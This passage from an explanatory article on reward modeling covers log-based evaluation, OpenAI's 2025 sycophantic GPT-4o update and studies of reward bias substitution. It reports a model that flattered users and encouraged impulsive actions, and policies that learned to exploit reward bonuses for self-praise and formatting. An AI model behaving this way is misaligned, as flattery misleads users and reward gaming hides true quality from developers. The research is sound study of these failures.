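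The estimate is correct if either the experiment's probabilities or the outcome model is correct. A developer who ran the experiment knows the probabilities, so errors in the log can't bias the result. The log can still make the estimate more precise if the outcome model has some predictive power and the developer uses a language model to generate many more texts than the experiment contains.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, both versions outperformed the baselines, and the doubly robust one also performed well under difficult confounding. In practice, however, the weights can become very large. If the policy gives each word of a 200-word text a probability 5% higher than in the experiment, the text's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few texts can then dominate the estimate. The method also has no data on kinds of text that the experiment never showed.

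### When users choose the model

Logs can also mislead a developer comparing whole models. Suppose half of all programming tasks are hard, but model A gets mostly hard ones because programmers turn to it when they are stuck. In the table, 80% of A's tasks and 20% of B's are hard.

| | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average in the log | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
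| Model A | 50% | 90% | 58% | 70% |
| Model B | 30% | 80% | 70% | 55% |

A is better at both kinds of task, yet B looks better in the log. Recording task difficulty would solve the problem, but the log may not include it.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources: a large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns each model on stored prompts. They prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to identify how well each model would do:

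value of model a for prompt x = average of r(x, output), over the outputs that a would write

Here r(x, output) is the average score that an output receives in the experiment. In the log, people who like concise prose may pick a concise model, so most readers of concise answers already favor them. Random assignment makes the output independent of hidden tastes among people who enter the same prompt, so r is an unbiased scoring rule. The simulator provides the outputs to score.

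The proof assumes that the simulator reproduces what the model would really write and that its outputs resemble those in the experiment. It also assumes that people score a given output the same way in the experiment and in ordinary use, and that the experiment's prompts are representative. Finally, the model's output must depend only on the recorded prompt and chance, which rules out long conversations in which the user's hidden tastes shape later replies.

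For models included in the experiment, averaging their randomized scores would identify the same values. The simulator's main benefit is precision, because a rating of one model's answer also helps to score similar answers from other models.

Similarly, the log can reduce the error of the estimates, but they are valid without it. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six methods. One uses only the experiment and another only the log. A third learns a compact description of the texts from the log and uses the experiment to fit the scores. A fourth corrects the log's predictions with the experiment, much as Lin and colleagues do, and the last two pool data from both sources.

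No method was best in every test on summarization, coding and simulated data. Performance depended mainly on how many randomized scores were available and how closely the patterns in the log matched the outcome of interest. The pooled method that models the log's remaining errors performed best in some settings but often did poorly on summarization. The summarization and coding tests used stored outputs with artificial logs and experiments, so they don't show which method would work best for a particular product.

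### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Random assignment does not solve every problem with user feedback, as a well-known failure shows. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

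The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including those to feedback, memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. It believed that their combined effect had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift.

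An invented example shows how such weakening could work. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point lower than a frank one, and user feedback scores it 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback, the flattering reply is behind by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is ahead by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, although neither signal has changed.

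Before the release, most of OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. A/B tests suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and later said this was the wrong decision.

An A/B test assigns versions to users, so the result can't be explained by people choosing the version they already preferred. The test may have measured users' immediate reactions correctly, but those reactions were a poor guide to whether the model served them well. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI likewise said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when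 A/B tests look good.

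## Does a corrected reward stay corrected once a model is trained on it?

An unbiased estimate of people's taste for length applies to the responses they compared. Training then moves the policy toward higher-scoring responses, which may be unlike anything in the original data. Economists face a similar problem when a carmaker learns which features sell and redesigns its cars, because estimates based on the old lineup may not fit the new one.

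A reward that looks almost free of length bias on preference data can still show that bias on a policy's own responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Park and colleagues in which the rewards implied by DPO-trained models correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on responses from the trained policies. Adding a length penalty shortened the responses, but in 11 of 12 settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in their reward.

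Correcting one attribute can also lead the policy to exploit another, a problem that Max Lamparth and colleagues name and study in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

### A correction fitted to one set of responses

Lamparth and colleagues define a reward's reliance on an attribute as the attribute's coefficient in a linear regression of the reward's scores on a list of attributes. This coefficient depends on the responses in the regression as well as on the reward model. If a developer subtracts the length coefficient times length from every score, the corrected scores for the same responses have zero reliance on length and unchanged reliance on every other attribute.

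On different responses, the reliance on length can return. Suppose the annotators' taste for length is curved:

0.2 × length + 0.05 × length²

Suppose a reward includes 0.2 × length + 0.05 × length², where length is measured in hundreds of words above or below the average in the original data. If lengths are spread symmetrically around that average, the squared term doesn't affect the slope of a linear regression, so the regression estimates the reward's reliance on length as 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 × length leaves 0.05 × length² in the reward. Now suppose training makes the average response 200 words longer, perhaps by adding substance. The slope of the squared term around the new average is 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.2, so the corrected reward rises with length as steeply there as the original reward did around the old average.

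If the reward is linear in the attributes, the correction holds for any set of responses. But training can still change attributes the developer did not correct for.

### Removing a taste for length can increase confidence

Suppose annotators also like responses that sound confident, whether or not they are right. In the starting model's responses, confidence tends to go with brevity, because hedging takes words. To add this to the running example, let its variances describe single responses from the starting model. Confidence has a variance of 1, a covariance of −0.5 with length and no correlation with quality. The reward is:

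quality + 0.2 × length + 0.3 × confidence

If all the attributes are normally distributed, the policy that maximizes the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model changes the average of each attribute by:

change = (1/λ) × sum of (weight in the reward × covariance with that attribute)

where λ is the weight on the penalty. With λ = 1, average confidence rises by 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.2. The taste for length holds confidence down, because longer responses tend to sound less sure. If the developer removes the taste for length, confidence rises by 0.3 instead.

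Removing a term also makes the reward smaller, so the policy moves less at the same λ. The table therefore uses a lower λ for the corrected rewards, so that all three policies end up equally far from the starting model.

| Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.25 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Taste for length removed | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Both tastes removed | 1.16 | 0 | 1.74 |

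Removing only the taste for length from the reward makes the policy more confident and slightly worse, even though the estimate of that taste, 0.2, is exactly right. Removing the taste for confidence as well improves quality. Responses still get longer in that case, because more substantive responses take more words.

Without the adjustment to λ, a perfect correction would appear to do harm. With λ = 1 throughout, quality would rise by 1.7 under the uncorrected reward and by only 1.5 if the reward were quality itself. Lamparth and colleagues also warn that corrections change the scale of a reward, and recommend restoring the original scale before comparing policies.

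### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They ask whether true quality or the average of any other spurious attribute changed. An attribute is spurious if it provides no further information about quality once the other attributes are known.

| True quality | No other spurious attribute changes | Another spurious attribute changes |
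|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A change in either direction counts, so a length correction that also made the policy less sycophantic would be a contaminated success. The right-hand column therefore includes some outcomes a developer would welcome.

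The outcome can also depend on the data used for the correction. In one simulation with a curved taste, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average of the targeted attribute in the original data. This change moved the estimated reliance from 1.0 to −1.4 and the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To look for substitution in a real model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

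They then asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state its confidence in each answer. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The fourth row of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
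|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct answer has higher confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The stronger penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem. The policy trained without a penalty was about as confident and accurate as the starting model, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answer when the user objected, did not change significantly.

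Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models are already biased against. Fein and colleagues provide evidence of that bias. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%.

The experiment shows harm more clearly than substitution. Confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing gap between them came from the loss of accuracy. Overcorrection could also explain that loss. The researchers did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence when scoring the new responses. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

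The penalties were also round numbers rather than estimates of a preference for length. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped responses at 256 tokens. The stronger penalty made responses shorter than the starting model's. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a developer penalizes length heavily. Removing a carefully estimated preference for length may have different effects.

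### Two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing corrections on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. One was Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, which subtracts the average score at each length.

The other came from Fein and colleagues, including Lamparth. They run a reward model on long and short correct answers to the same questions and average its internal representations for each group separately. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents length. Before the model scores a response, they remove the part of the response's representation that lies along this direction.

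The test generated 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, instead of training a model. The table covers 512 AlpacaEval prompts. It shows the correlations between score and length among responses to the same prompt, and the length-adjusted win rates of the selected responses against those selected using the uncorrected reward.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
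|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. But selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Calibration also lowered the accuracy of the responses AllenAI-Llama-8B selected on grade-school math problems, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

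Removing the direction reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models and improved the win rate for four of them. This method may have worked better here because its direction comes from answers to the same question.

Much of the problem with calibration seems to come from pooling prompts, not from a change in the responses. Fitting it within each prompt might avoid the problem without any training. The test did not measure other attributes, so the win rates below 50% could reflect either overcorrection or substitution.

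### Which attributes might take the place of length

Confidence is one candidate, and sycophancy may be another. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the writer's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for the model and the post. Rewarding brevity could therefore also reward taking the user's side.

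When the researchers instead measured sycophancy by the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on who was at fault, the difference in length was only 15 characters, and the interval just included zero. The two measures agreed on 72% of responses. Neither shows that shortening a response makes it more sycophantic, and the training experiment found no clear change in sycophancy.

How soon a policy exploits an attribute may depend on how often the attribute accompanies success. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on rewards with known biases. Each reward was an AI judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as self-praise, certain words or a particular format.

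The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On an instruction-following dataset, this began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues also measured each feature's association with good responses in the first 60 steps and found odds ratios of 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53, respectively. The policy thus exploited the features with higher odds ratios sooner. Three runs on medical questions followed the same order.

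Six runs are not many, but the pattern is plausible because training that reinforces good responses also makes the features that often appear in them more common. Attributes that are positively correlated with quality, and so hardest to separate from it in preference data, may also be the ones a policy exploits first.

Short tests can miss exploitation that starts late. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a correction by using the corrected reward to select the best of several responses or to train a model briefly. A run of 100 steps would have ended before the exploitation began in four of Wang and colleagues' six cases.

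### What the original data cannot reveal

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the original responses can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates and measures of reliance. It holds even if the test uses the true quality of every response.

The proof uses an example with three attributes, which could be length, confidence and quality. They are uncorrelated in the original data, and the reward is their sum. The correction removes length from this sum. The proof then uses the same corrected reward to train four starting models that differ only in how length correlates with the other attributes in their responses. The table shows the effect of the correction with λ = 1.

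| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original data, the reward and the correction are identical in all four cases, so every test on those data gives the same result.

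Economists face the same limit when they predict how carmakers will respond to a tax on engine size. They need to know what it costs to redesign a car as well as what buyers want. Similarly, predicting how training will change a model requires knowing how attributes are correlated in the starting model's responses, because those correlations determine which attributes change together.

The exception is when the starting model wrote the original responses. The developer can then estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each response by exp(score/λ), normalized for each prompt. Like Lin and colleagues' weights for logged texts, these weights become unreliable when the policy moves toward responses the starting model rarely writes.

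A matching result shows that the developer can determine the outcome by training one policy on each reward and measuring the true quality and every spurious attribute of their responses. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the measurements are hard to obtain, since a judge that shares the reward model's biases could rate a harmful correction as successful. The list of attributes may also be incomplete, so a good result establishes only that there was "no substitution within the measured panel".

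None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed has been shown to meet this standard. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, including the two that they tested themselves. Twelve others, including ODIN and RRM, improved quality, but their evaluations reported too little about other attributes to rule out substitution. Evaluations of the remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. No evaluation of any of the 30 measured confidence in those responses. The standard is demanding, and a method that falls short of it may still have worked.

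### Several attributes at once, and new comparisons

An instrument or control function can give the right coefficient on length, but the worked example shows that correcting for length alone may not be enough. A developer also needs to estimate the tastes for attributes that vary with length, and to remove all the unwanted tastes from the reward together.

With Fein and colleagues' method, a developer can in principle remove several directions at once, after adjusting them so that they do not overlap. The method worked for length, hedging and the position of an answer, but sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles were too complex for a single direction to capture.

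Lamparth and colleagues doubt that causal inference can solve the problem. They argue that ordinary preference data do not justify the assumptions needed to identify an attribute's direct effect on true quality, and that most existing corrections remove associations rather than estimate that effect. They make an exception for interventions, which include the random edits and instructions that a developer can use as instruments.

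Randomization answers only part of this objection. Choices between randomly edited responses can show how much people like length, but not how much length contributes to quality. A developer who has already decided to disregard any preference for padding needs to know only how length affects choices.

One experiment can vary several attributes. For each response, the developer could decide at random whether to add padding and, separately, whether to add a hedge, which gives four versions. A logit fitted to people's choices between these versions could estimate their tastes for length and confidence. It would need to include both attributes, because a hedge also adds words. Fein and colleagues' test of hedging similarly changes the phrasing and keeps the question and answer the same, but it measures reward scores instead of people's choices.

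Even these estimates apply only to the responses in the experiment. With the curved taste, edits to responses of the original average length would give a slope of 0.2. Repeating the edits on responses that training had lengthened by 200 words would give a slope of 0.4. The correction already removes only 0.2 of that, so the developer would need to update it and continue training.

Developers could include randomly edited responses in each new round of comparisons. The edits should cover attributes that have changed since the previous round, even if annotators' taste for them seemed unimportant at first. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the reward included a bonus for self-praise from the start, but the policy took more than 450 training steps to exploit it on each dataset.
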